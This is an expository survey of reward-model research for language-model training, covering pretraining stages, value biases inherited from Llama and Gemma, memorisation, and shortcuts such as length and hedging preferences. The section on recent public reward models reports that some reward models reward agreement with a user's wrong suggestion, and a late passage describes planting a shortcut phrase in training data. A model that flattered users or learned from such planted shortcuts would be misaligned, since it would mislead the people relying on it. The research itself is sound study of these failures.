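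To build the training data, the researchers took the opening of a document and chose two policies at random from a pool of 184 language models and checkpoints. One policy wrote two continuations and the other wrote one. The reward model reads the opening, a reference continuation and a candidate continuation, then scores the candidate. Training raises the score when the same policy wrote both the reference and the candidate, and lowers it when different policies did. The data came to 3.6 trillion tokens, a fifth the size of Qwen2.5's pretraining data.

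At this point the model can detect differences between policies, but it still needs human rankings to learn which ones to score higher. For each prompt, annotators rank three responses. The best one becomes the reference, and the model learns to score the second-best above the worst. POLAR therefore needs a good reference answer whenever it scores a response, including throughout reinforcement learning. Obtaining these references takes extra work, and a good answer that differs from the reference might score too low.

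Later researchers have tried to do without human labels at other points in training. *GRAM-R$^2$* (2025) trains a reward model to reason before its verdict, using labels the model itself produces for unlabelled pairs. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* describes a 2026 text reward model by Fan and colleagues that learned to prefer the real continuation of a web page to continuations of other pages. This could teach relevance, but it does not directly show which of two relevant answers is better. *WildReward* (2026) used people's feedback from ordinary chatbot conversations, and its reward models matched or beat conventional ones without any annotated pairs.

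WorldPM gives a reason for caution when a model labels or filters the data. Wang, Lin and colleagues used an existing reward model to select Stack Exchange pairs where its ranking differed from the voters', and trained a new model on those pairs alone. The new model scored between 16% and 20% on RewardBench, so reversing its choices would have given about 80% to 84%. The pairs looked like noise, but the new model learned a consistent preference from them, opposite to the existing model's. Keeping only the pairs where a reward model's ranking matches the human one can pass on its preferences in the same way.

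### Separating the stage from extra data and model size

An extra stage also means more text and more weight updates, and either might help alone. Askell and colleagues tested this by separating the two parts of their training loss. Models trained only to predict the better text in each pair did no better than models without the stage. Models trained only to score the pairs did better with few human comparisons but worse with more. Models trained to do both did best. The researchers suspect that scoring alone teaches shortcuts such as length, and that predicting text preserves more useful features. Yang and colleagues later used the same combination to limit the distortion caused by a random reward head.

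GRAM's ablations test the unlabelled stage and label smoothing separately. With a 3-billion-weight Llama model, the plain generative model scored 78.8 on RewardBench. Smoothing alone raised this to 80.2, the unlabelled stage alone to 82.1, and both together to 83.6. The unlabelled pairs came from the same collection as the labelled ones, so the gain did not require a new source of text. But the researchers did not give the plain model as much extra training. They also report that GRAM ranked responses almost as well without any labelled comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the starting model was a chat model that could probably judge responses already.

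WorldPM provides the best test of model size, because Wang, Lin and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes on three sets of comparisons, with and without the forum stage. The table averages their results on eight objective tests, adjusted for length and formatting.

| Labelled comparisons | 7 billion weights, no stage | 7 billion, with stage | 72 billion, no stage | 72 billion, with stage |
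|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 (HelpSteer2) | 67.3 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 74.9 |
| 100,000 (UltraFeedback) | 68.1 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 75.5 |
| 800,000 (RLHFlow) | 72.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.0 |

With 7,000 comparisons, the stage added 5.2 points to the larger model, while a tenfold increase in size without the stage added 2.4. With 800,000 comparisons, the increase in size added 5.7 points and the stage added less than 1. Forum votes can therefore replace some purpose-made comparisons, but they help less as the number of those comparisons grows, especially for the larger model. The three datasets differ in their prompts and labellers, so the rows don't isolate the effect of the number of comparisons.

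The stage also helped on a subjective test where more forum training alone had not. After training on HelpSteer2, the larger model predicted human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with 66.7% accuracy if it had gone through the stage and 64.8% if it had not. The forum votes may have taught the model features that it could use only after learning from other comparisons how to weigh them.

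POLAR's ablations separate the effect of its pretraining from the benefit of having a reference answer. The researchers used each reward model to train the policy InternLM3-8B-Instruct, which averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks before this training.

| Reward model | 1.8 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No extra stage, no reference | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| No extra stage, with reference | 59.5 | 60.8 |
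| POLAR | 62.6 | 63.2 |

The extra stage added 3.2 points for the small reward model and 2.4 for the large one, and the small model with the stage beat the large one without it. Fine-tuning the policy directly on the reference answers left its average at 56.4, so the references were useful for scoring responses but not for the policy to copy. The ablations don't include ordinary next-token training on the same 3.6 trillion tokens, so some of the gain may come from the additional text.

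The paper also reports that POLAR beats a 72-billion-weight WorldPM reward model, which brought the same policy to 60.5. But the 7-billion-weight model with references and no extra stage reached 60.8, so this comparison is weak evidence about which kind of pretraining is better. On tests of preference accuracy, the reward models without POLAR's extra stage were competitive with those that had it. Most of the difference appeared only when the researchers used the reward models to train a policy.

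## Llama and Gemma reward models: values carried over from pretraining

Two reward models can score equally well on benchmarks and still disagree on questions with no correct answer, such as what matters most in life. Researchers, most of them at Oxford, found such a disagreement between reward models built on Meta's Llama and those built on Google's Gemma, and traced it to the starting models.

### Scoring every one-word answer

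Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They gave reward models a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000, including word fragments, pieces of code and emoji. Sorting the scores gives a full ranking of one-token answers, so the result doesn't depend on which answers the researchers thought to try.

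They applied the method to ten leading reward models from RewardBench. One developer had trained two of these models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma 2 gave its highest score to "LOVE", followed by "felicity" and other spellings of "love". The one built on Llama 3.2 ranked three versions of "freedom" highest, with "LOVE" fourth.

The evidence across all ten models was less clear. The starting model alone accounted for 27% of the variation in how much the rankings differed between pairs of reward models. But reward models with similar positions on the RewardBench leaderboard also had similar rankings, and once the researchers controlled for leaderboard position, the starting model explained little more of the variation. The two explanations are hard to separate with so few models, because three of the four Gemma-based models held the top three positions and the six Llama-based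 models came next.

Christian and colleagues also noticed that reward models tended to score common words higher, both when asked for the best thing ever and when asked for the worst. They suspect that this comes from pretraining, because a model trained to predict text gives common words a higher probability. After they controlled for how positive or negative each word is, the effect remained significant in eight of the ten models for the "worst" question but in only two for the "best" question.

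### Agency and communion in ten public reward models

The follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, quantified these observations using word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated to study themes in people's writing. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals. Communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships with others.

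The researchers used ten reward models to rank 263 of these words as answers to 54 questions. Four of the models were built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. Half the questions asked for the best thing and half for the worst, in slightly different wordings. For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal matters because a model that simply gave certain words high scores, perhaps because they were common, would rank them highly for both kinds of question.

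The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were between 0.40 and 0.43. This statistic is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. If the ranks followed normal distributions, a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The two families therefore overlap a great deal. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had an average of 5 communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33.

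A second set of word lists covered five moral themes. Care words showed the same reversal as communion words. But the Gemma-based models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher than the Llama-based models did, both as the best thing and as the worst thing, and the Llama-based models ranked authority words higher in both cases. These three differences may have more to do with the words themselves than with values.

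The survey alone can't show that the starting model caused the difference, because public reward models also differ in other ways. Their developers used different training data and losses, and three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion weights, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion.

### The same difference before reward training

The researchers next computed the log-probabilities that the language models themselves, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 nouns from the lists, using only nouns that were single tokens in both vocabularies. Llama again ranked agency words higher as the best thing and Gemma ranked communion words higher, with the reverse for the worst thing. The instruction-tuned and pretrained versions both showed this pattern, so the difference existed before instruction tuning.

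They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. The log-ratio behind implicit reward models works for any two language models that could both write the same responses. With Gemma as the reference and Llama as the policy, it is

implied reward(y) = β log [Llama(y) / Gemma(y)] + constant.

Ideal training on this reward would turn Gemma into Llama. Llama was not trained this way, but researchers can use the formula to score tokens by the difference between the two models and find the highest and lowest, as they would with a reward model.

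The plain log-ratio works badly for this, because it can be very large for tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

weighted score(y) = ½ [Llama(y) + Gemma(y)] × log [Llama(y) / Gemma(y)].

The following made-up probabilities show the effect.

| Token | Gemma | Llama | Log-ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
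| Stray piece of code | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 6.91 | 0.000000003 |
| Freedom | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| Love | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.69 | −0.31 |

To check the weighted score, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". When they compared this copy with the original, the weighted score put all ten words at the top, while the plain log-ratio missed some of them.

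They then compared Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B, using the "greatest thing ever" question. Of the 85,517 tokens the two vocabularies share, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark for bold text. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 chat model (1 to 70 billion weights) with a Gemma 2 chat model (2 to 27 billion).

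The gap between the two words generally grew with model size. Larger models may not have stronger leanings, though, because the gap would also widen if a model put more of its probability on its first choice.

### Training on the same comparisons

For a controlled test, the researchers trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons, settings and Bradley–Terry loss for both. They trained one pair of models on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and four other pairs on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons, respectively, from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. Each run made two passes through its data.

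During the Skywork runs, the researchers saved the models every 1,000 updates and repeated the token search with the "greatest thing ever" question. The gap in how the two models ranked agency and communion words was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the first four, and then stayed about the same. The Gemma-based model came to score agency words such as "choice" higher and communion words such as "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score communion words such as "families" higher and agency words such as "decision" lower.

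With 16 comparisons per update, 4,000 updates cover 64,000 comparisons, less than one pass through the Skywork data. The second pass therefore did little to bring the models closer together. The final gap was smaller for models trained on larger datasets. The researchers estimate that about 100,000 comparisons were needed to reduce it substantially, but this figure is very approximate because only one pair of models was trained on more than 77,000. The source of the comparisons made little difference.

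It also doesn't apply to every starting model. Reward models built from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in an additional experiment favoured communion words even more than the Gemma-based ones did. The gap between the Qwen- and Llama-based models did not narrow during the Skywork runs and remained after training on 106,000 comparisons.

The researchers also tested Gemma- and Llama-based reward models that Yang and colleagues had trained with their extra loss for producing the chosen responses. The "love" and "freedom" models in the 2025 study were of this type. They still differed strongly on agency and communion after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. The extra loss may have contributed to this by preserving the starting model's leanings along with its useful features. Testing this would require reward models trained on the same comparisons without the extra loss.

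### What one-word answers can show

In the token search, reward models score one-word replies, but preference datasets mostly contain longer responses. Reward models therefore have little training data for such short replies, and the starting model may influence these scores more than it influences scores for ordinary responses. In a full answer about careers or families, accuracy and relevance could easily outweigh a small preference for words about freedom.

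Scoring single tokens can also produce strange results. After the Skywork training, the Qwen-based model's highest-scoring answer to the "greatest thing ever" question was "ERCHANTABILITY", apparently a piece of "MERCHANTABILITY", a word common in software licences. Averages over long word lists are more reliable than the top few tokens, but they still only measure how the model scores isolated words.

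Christian and colleagues (2025) used an optimisation method to search for high-scoring answers of two or three tokens. The best answers to the "greatest thing ever" question contained "LIFE" and "LOVE", much like the best single tokens. However, they ran these searches on a Gemma-based reward model, so the results don't show whether the difference between Gemma-based and Llama-based models carries over to longer answers.

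The 54 questions are rewordings of only two questions, so they provide less variety than their number suggests. The controlled runs used starting models with only 2 or 3 billion weights, and the researchers tracked only agency and communion during training. They also don't report repeating each run with different random seeds, although the seed can change a reward model's scores.

The training method may also have helped preserve the starting models' leanings. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a restricted correction to them. At the rank they used, the correction to a 3,000-by-3,000 table of weights has 192,000 adjustable numbers instead of 9 million. They also set the learning rate to one-twentieth of the value they used to make Gemma favour words about authority. Training all the weights, or using a higher learning rate, might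 close the gap with fewer comparisons.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that differences between starting models also persist in policies (*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*). They described situations in which someone asks a speaker for an opinion on something, such as a cake, that the speaker has privately rated from one to five stars. The policy chose what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". From these choices, they estimated how much weight the policy gave to being informative, being kind and making the right impression.

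Researchers trained policies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two preference datasets, using two training algorithms. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The Qwen policies gave more weight to being informative than the Llama ones, and changing the dataset shifted both but did not close the gap. The Qwen policies also generally gave slightly less weight to kindness, although the Qwen-based reward models had ranked communion words higher than the Llama-based ones did. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and measures differ, but they are a reason not to treat a preference for communion words as a general measure of a model's values.

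### Why comparisons can leave a leaning in place

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points to any response that praises independence. The bonus doesn't change the difference when neither response gets it, as with two recipes, or when both do, as with two speeches praising independence. These comparisons therefore don't train the model to remove the bonus. Whether the bonus agrees with human choices can be tested only by comparisons in which one response praises independence and the other doesn't.

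This explains how a leaning can survive, but not why it matches the starting model's. The reward head starts with random weights, so the leaning must come from somewhere else, possibly the hidden representation. Suppose one number in the representation is high when an answer fits the question, and comparisons about recipes and code train the head to give this number a positive weight. If the number is higher for "freedom" in Llama and for "love" in Gemma, the same comparisons will produce different rankings. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and they say that finding out how reward models inherit values will require tools for examining the models' internals.

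Ordinary preference data seem to contain few comparisons that would correct such a leaning. *Value Imprint* (2024) classified the values in three datasets used for RLHF and found that seeking information and gaining knowledge dominated, while empathy, tolerance, justice and well-being were among the least common.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such data on policies by training Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and tracking their answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly. For example, training on real chatbot conversations raised a 3-billion-weight Llama model's average probability of taking a neutral position on immigration by 0.38, with almost all of the increase in the first tenth of training.

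Preference training on UltraFeedback then had a smaller effect. Across three topics and three training algorithms, most changes were 0.13 or less, although one algorithm raised the probability of a supportive position on climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues argue that the changes were small because the chosen and rejected responses took nearly the same positions on these topics. When they created comparisons between responses with clearly different positions, preference training could change the policies' positions.

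The results also suggest that some differences between chat models come from fine-tuning, not pretraining. The pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama already differed in agency and communion, but for other values, comparing two chat models can't show which stage caused the difference.

Preference data lack these contrasts partly because language models usually write the responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model never writes the religious reply, annotators can't choose it.

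Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models respond to everyday requests, several times each. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses from the same model included one that reflected traditional values. When they instead asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They then trained policies to favour particular values, using comparisons labelled by GPT-4o. When the comparisons used ordinary responses, GPT-4o judged the trained policies little closer to the intended values than the original models. When they used the more varied responses, it preferred the trained policies about 70% to 90% of the time. The models could already express these values when asked, so the ordinary comparisons had failed to teach them only because the responses were too similar.

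### Whose opinions reward models favour

Reward models also share leanings, whether they were built on Llama or Gemma. Christian and colleagues compared their ten reward models with rankings from a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas. The average rank correlation was 0.29 between the reward models and the people, and 0.55 between pairs of reward models. People ranked "Universe" first, while the reward models ranked it around 320th on average. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the site's users aren't a representative sample and were asked which item they ranked higher, not which was the greatest.

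Another shared leaning is towards secular values. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models used as judges and two reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, on pairs of responses written to express opposite positions on World Values Survey questions. It found a strong secular leaning when the models had no information about the user. Zhang and colleagues found the same leaning in the responses of their 21 language models, so comparisons between such responses would do little to correct it in a reward model.

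*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found a political leaning in reward models trained on data meant to teach truthfulness. The researchers trained reward models of several sizes from Pythia, a family of pretrained models, on four such datasets. Of the 12 resulting models, 11 scored left-leaning statements higher on average than right-leaning ones, and larger models usually leaned further left. This remained true when the researchers left out the explicitly political examples. The leaning may have come from the starting models or from less obvious patterns in the datasets.

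*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with American survey respondents. It used a softmax to turn each model's scores for the possible answers to a question into percentages that could be compared with people's answers. The rankings of which groups each model matched best were broadly similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. People from the American South and people with less formal education were among the closest matches.

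These matches depend partly on the size of the scores, which varies a lot between reward models. If a model's scores for the answers are close together, the calculation gives every answer a similar percentage, and the model will appear to agree most with groups whose members are evenly divided. A match therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model favours opinions typical of that group.

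Reward models can also be sensitive to how people write. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports biases against African American Language. In some cases, the response a reward model scored higher changed when the researchers changed the dialect. It isn't clear how much of this comes from the starting models and how much from the comparisons.

Telling a reward model about the user has had mixed results. Elle added descriptions of demographic groups to the prompts and found that this did not reliably bring the models closer to those groups' opinions. Ghate and colleagues instead described a user's values and preferred style. The best model then chose the response that suited the user about 75% of the time, up from 42%. When they included only the details relevant to the question, the best models were right more than 99% of the time, so the main difficulty was picking out those details from a long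 description.

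## What reward models memorise and which shortcuts they learn

A reward model gets some of its leanings from its starting model and others from the comparisons. Training can fit a comparison without helping the model judge new ones, either by memorising that pair or by strengthening a crude rule, such as "longer is better", that agrees with most of the choices. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured which pairs reward models memorise and which rules they apply to unseen pairs.

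### Measuring memorisation one pair at a time

Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, compares reward models that trained on a pair with otherwise similar ones that did not:

memorisation = (average probability given to the human choice when the pair is in the training data) − (the same average when the pair is held out).

If models trained on a pair give the human choice an average probability of 0.95 and models not trained on it give 0.55, memorisation is the difference, 0.40. The models would have ranked this pair correctly without training on it, but most of their confidence came from having seen the answer. A low value can mean either that the models could already rank the pair or that training failed to teach it. For example, memorisation is 0.05 both for a pair that goes from 0.90 to 0.95 and for one that goes from 0.10 to 0.15. The researchers therefore also examined the two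 averages separately.

The human choices came from two datasets, PRISM and COMMUNITY. PRISM has about 57,900 comparisons from some 1,400 people in 38 countries. At the start of each conversation, users rated responses from up to four of 21 chat models on a scale from 1 to 100. COMMUNITY is the English-language part of a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected for their work on more varied responses. About 770 people in India and the United States picked the best of four responses by a single model, and their choices gave 137,000 comparisons.

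Verhoeven and colleagues drew 25 overlapping subsets from each dataset and trained a reward model on each subset, starting from Llama-3.2-1B. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. They held out all of a person's comparisons together, so that a model couldn't learn someone's tastes from one pair and apply them to a held-out pair.

After three passes through the data, the reward models ranked 63% of held-out pairs correctly on PRISM and 69% on COMMUNITY. Accuracy was higher after one pass, at 65% and 72%, but the researchers kept training to make memorisation easier to see. Ordinary training runs, which often stop after one pass, probably memorise less. But the researchers also used LoRA, which tends to produce less memorisation than training all the weights. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-weight model gave strongly correlated results, with slightly more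 memorisation.

For most pairs both averages were high, and strongly memorised pairs were rare. To find out what those pairs had in common, the researchers labelled each response with 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal, and added the datasets' information about the users and chat models. They trained a small network to predict memorisation from the differences between the chosen and rejected responses. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and 33% on COMMUNITY. These associations may not be causal, and each held-out average comes from only five reward models.

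### Clear preferences, familiar authors and long answers

Reward models memorised pairs most strongly when people's preferences were clearest. On PRISM, the further apart a user had rated two responses, the more confidently the models ranked them after training on the pair. But their predictions for held-out pairs barely changed with the rating gap, except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues think a reward model should instead rank obvious pairs by general rules and memorise only the subtle or controversial ones.

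Part of the PRISM result may come from the training loss, which included the rating gap. But the same pattern appeared on COMMUNITY, where the loss did not include the gap and the researchers estimated it from different users' choices on the same prompt. It is not clear that memorising close calls would be better, since many of them reflect personal taste or a mistake, and remembering those would not help with other people's prompts.

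The reward models also memorised patterns that came from how the data were collected. On PRISM, the most important feature was which chat model had written each response. The reward models were not given the chat models' names but could identify them from their writing, and they ranked the 21 chat models in nearly the same order as the users did. Preferring the response from the higher-ranked chat model is a useful rule when some chat models are better than others. It fails when a usually weaker model gives the better response, and the reward models could rank many of those pairs correctly only after training on them. The rule is also of little use for training a policy, because the policy writes all the responses being compared.

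On COMMUNITY, the clearest effect involved people with at most a secondary education. The reward models predicted these people's choices much worse when they had not trained on them. Nearly all of these people joined in a second recruitment wave, which Zhang and colleagues added to reach people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in the group's English or topics, and conclude that the reward models had memorised a trait specific to this group. Since education and recruitment wave almost coincide, we can't tell from the data which one matters. Real differences in taste between the groups could also produce this result.

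For pairs outside the training data, the reward models relied on simpler rules. They did well when the chosen response was longer or more complex, or when only the chosen response complied with the request. When people had preferred a short answer or a refusal, the reward models often had to memorise the exception. The length number in the earlier update example causes the same kind of error.

A separate analysis of the models' hidden representations showed similar patterns in PRISM. The most memorised pairs tended to have short winning responses, sometimes a single word. Pairs that the reward models ranked confidently, whether or not they had trained on them, tended to have long, neutral winners that did what the user asked. Pairs with middling probabilities in both cases were often about political controversies, where the better response depends on who is asking.

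### Biases in recent public reward models

A 1-billion-weight model trained on noisy choices may be unusually dependent on shortcuts. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four strong recent reward models and an older one built on DeBERTa, a much smaller language model. Three of the recent ones belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose developers trained different starting models on the same comparisons. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

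To test for length bias, the researchers paired an incorrect solution to a school maths problem with a correct one, each about 170 words long. They had a language model expand the correct solution to about 480 words without changing the answer. To test for overconfidence, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers and measured how much less accurately the reward model picked them over plainly stated wrong answers. To test for sycophancy, they took questions the reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user.

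| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct solution | Accuracy, long correct solution | Points lost when the correct answer hedges | Agrees with user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |
| Ai2, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |

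The old model showed the familiar preference for length. It could not tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it picked the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was longer. The recent models erred the other way, often ranking a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove length bias from the training data overcorrected. The preference for shorter solutions seems to depend on the task, however. On RewardBench 2, all four recent models still tended to give longer responses higher scores, perhaps because those responses were often better.

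All five models also preferred direct answers to hedged ones, whether the answer was right or wrong. OpenAI's researchers had suspected the opposite problem, a preference for hedging, in InstructGPT, whose labellers were told to reward humility.

The three Skywork models were trained on the same comparisons but started from different models. All three gave lower scores to long solutions and hedged answers, which suggests that these tendencies came from the comparisons. The sizes of the effects varied with the starting model. But at 8 billion weights, the two Llama-based models, which were trained on different data, differed more on length and sycophancy than the Skywork models built on Llama and Qwen did. This is only a rough guide, because there was just one reward model for each combination of training data and starting model.

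The order of the options in a multiple-choice question also affected accuracy. Most of the recent models were more accurate when the correct option came first than when it came last, while the DeBERTa model strongly favoured the last option. When the prompt listed the options in a sentence, the Llama-based Skywork model's accuracy on maths questions differed by 24 points between the first and last positions, but on another dataset it did not differ. This effect is separate from the order effect in generative reward models.

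To test the effect of style, Fein and colleagues calculated how much more probable each response was under one language model than under nine others, and compared this with the response's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. This fits with the PRISM result and with Malik and colleagues' finding that reward models slightly favour their own starting model's writing. The test didn't hold quality constant, so some of the correlation may arise because responses typical of a good language model are better.

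### When a rewrite should not change the ranking, and when it should

Changing the wording of a comparison without changing its meaning can also expose shortcuts. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of changes to the original RewardBench, including paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code. They tested ten of the highest-scoring public reward models, including generative ones. Accuracy fell for all types of model, in some cases to below chance.

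The benchmark's maths questions are flawed because every correct solution puts the final answer in a typeset box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy dropped from over 95% to as low as 73%, so part of the original score came from recognising the format.

Some of the changes, such as encoding the prompt with a letter-substitution cipher, are much more extreme than anything a user would type. Paraphrasing is a fairer test, and it lowered the accuracy of a reward model that the researchers trained themselves by 5 to 12 points, depending on the category. Razin and colleagues found a drop in the same range, about 6 points, with paraphrased chat responses.

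To address this, Wu and colleagues trained a second reward model with an extra loss term that penalised giving a response and its paraphrase different scores. The table compares this model with the standard one.

| RewardBench category | Standard, original wording | Standard, all changes | With paraphrase term, original wording | With paraphrase term, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
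| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The extra term made accuracy more stable overall across the changes, most of which were not used in training, but it lowered accuracy on the original wording by 2 to 6 points. On safety, the model with the extra term was less accurate than the standard one even on the changed texts, so its smaller drop in accuracy there was not an improvement. Adding the paraphrases to the training data was less effective than penalising the difference in scores.

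Stability is only useful if the reward model still responds to changes that matter. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which the right ranking depends on what the user asks for. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, then four prompts that each made a different response the most suitable. In a task about the term "armed robbery", a terse, formal definition suits a request for the precise legal meaning, while a long, casual explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

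This design cancels out any fixed preference for a style. If a reward model ignored the prompt and always ranked the four responses in the same order, the right response would come first, second, third and last once each. The model would pick the right response for one prompt in four and rank 50% of pairs correctly. The best model with 8 billion weights, which Skywork built on Qwen3, ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly and picked the right response from four 49.2% of the time. It was clearly using the prompt, but much less well than its benchmark accuracy suggests. Fein and colleagues measured that accuracy at 85.4% on RewardBench 2, where most questions also have four options.

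Zhou and Li also wrote each prompt in three ways. The same model ranked all four responses identically across the three versions 58% of the time. This test is strict, because even swapping the two worst responses counts as a failure. Random rankings would agree less than 1% of the time. Larger models did not solve the problem. A model with 235 billion weights, asked to write out a full ranking, was about as accurate as Skywork's reward model but gave consistent rankings only 16% of the time.

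Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, so the results may not carry over exactly to real users, who may describe what they want less clearly. The benchmark also covers style rather than deeper preferences. But the prompts state or strongly imply the preferred style, which should make the task easier than guessing what an unknown user wants.

### Removing a bias from a trained reward model

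If a bias corresponds to a direction in the hidden representation, developers can remove it without retraining. Fein and colleagues collected pairs of texts that differed mainly in the unwanted feature, such as long and short versions of a correct solution. They averaged the hidden representations of each group, took the difference between the averages, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction p. They then replaced each hidden representation h with

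new h = h − α (p · h) p,

where α controls how much of the direction to remove. With α = 1, nothing is left of h along p, so the reward head can no longer use it. If p were exactly the length number in the earlier example, this would set that number to zero. In a real model, p may also contain part of what makes a response good, and removing it would remove that as well.

The method corrected for length well in most of the models. The gap between short and long correct solutions fell from 25 points to 6 in the Ai2 model and from 14 to 3 in Skywork's Qwen3-8B model, but only from 7.5 to 5.5 in Skywork's Llama model. The DeBERTa model lost its advantage on long solutions and did slightly worse than guessing, so it had been relying almost entirely on length for these problems.

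The change reduced the accuracy lost when correct answers were hedged to less than 2 points in every model, and the DeBERTa model and the smallest Skywork model became slightly more accurate when correct answers were hedged. But it also weakened the preference for plain correct answers over hedged ones, which a reward model should keep. Skywork's Qwen3-8B model had always favoured the plain version on maths questions it could answer, and after the change it did so 74% of the time.

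The length correction lowered general accuracy slightly, with the five models' average on RewardBench 2 falling from 70.1% to 69.3%. The largest loss among the four recent models was 1.9 points. The statistical test only ruled out an average loss of 5 points or more. In best-of-64 sampling on maths problems, the correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The right value of α depends on the model. A related test used a correlation to measure whether a reward model favoured a stated confidence level that matched the answer's correctness. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's Qwen3-8B model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for its Llama model. Half-strength removal left the Llama model's correlation unchanged.

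The method did not fix sycophancy. Removing the direction for agreeing with the user sometimes made reward models less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but it also made them less likely to accept correct ones. The Ai2 model accepted 28% of correct suggestions on maths questions it had got wrong, down from 96%, and it accepted wrong suggestions more often than before. Agreement is a flaw only when the user is wrong, so a single correction that ignores whether the user is right can't separate flattery from good judgement. Fein and colleagues argue that style bias is also too closely tied to content for a simple correction to remove it.

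### Training the reward head to ignore incidental features

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a design that does not start from a chosen bias. It splits the hidden representation into two lists of numbers, one for features that determine quality and one for incidental features such as length. The reward head uses only the quality list. A second head is trained to predict human choices from the incidental list, and training adjusts the split to make this prediction fail. A third network is trained to rebuild the original representation from both lists, which prevents the split from discarding information.

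Compared with a standard reward model, CausalRM raised average accuracy on familiar data from 67.9% to 70.1% for maths and from 70.6% to 72.3% for dialogue. On unfamiliar data, average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 85.6% for maths and from 59.7% to 62.3% for dialogue. CausalRM's scores for correct maths solutions also varied much less with the length of the solution.

The researchers then planted a shortcut by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. If they did this independently for each response, 68% of pairs had the phrase in exactly one response, and in 94% of those pairs it was in the chosen one. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected responses. Compared with training on clean data, average accuracy on familiar data fell by 11.4 points for the standard reward model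 and 1.7 points for CausalRM.

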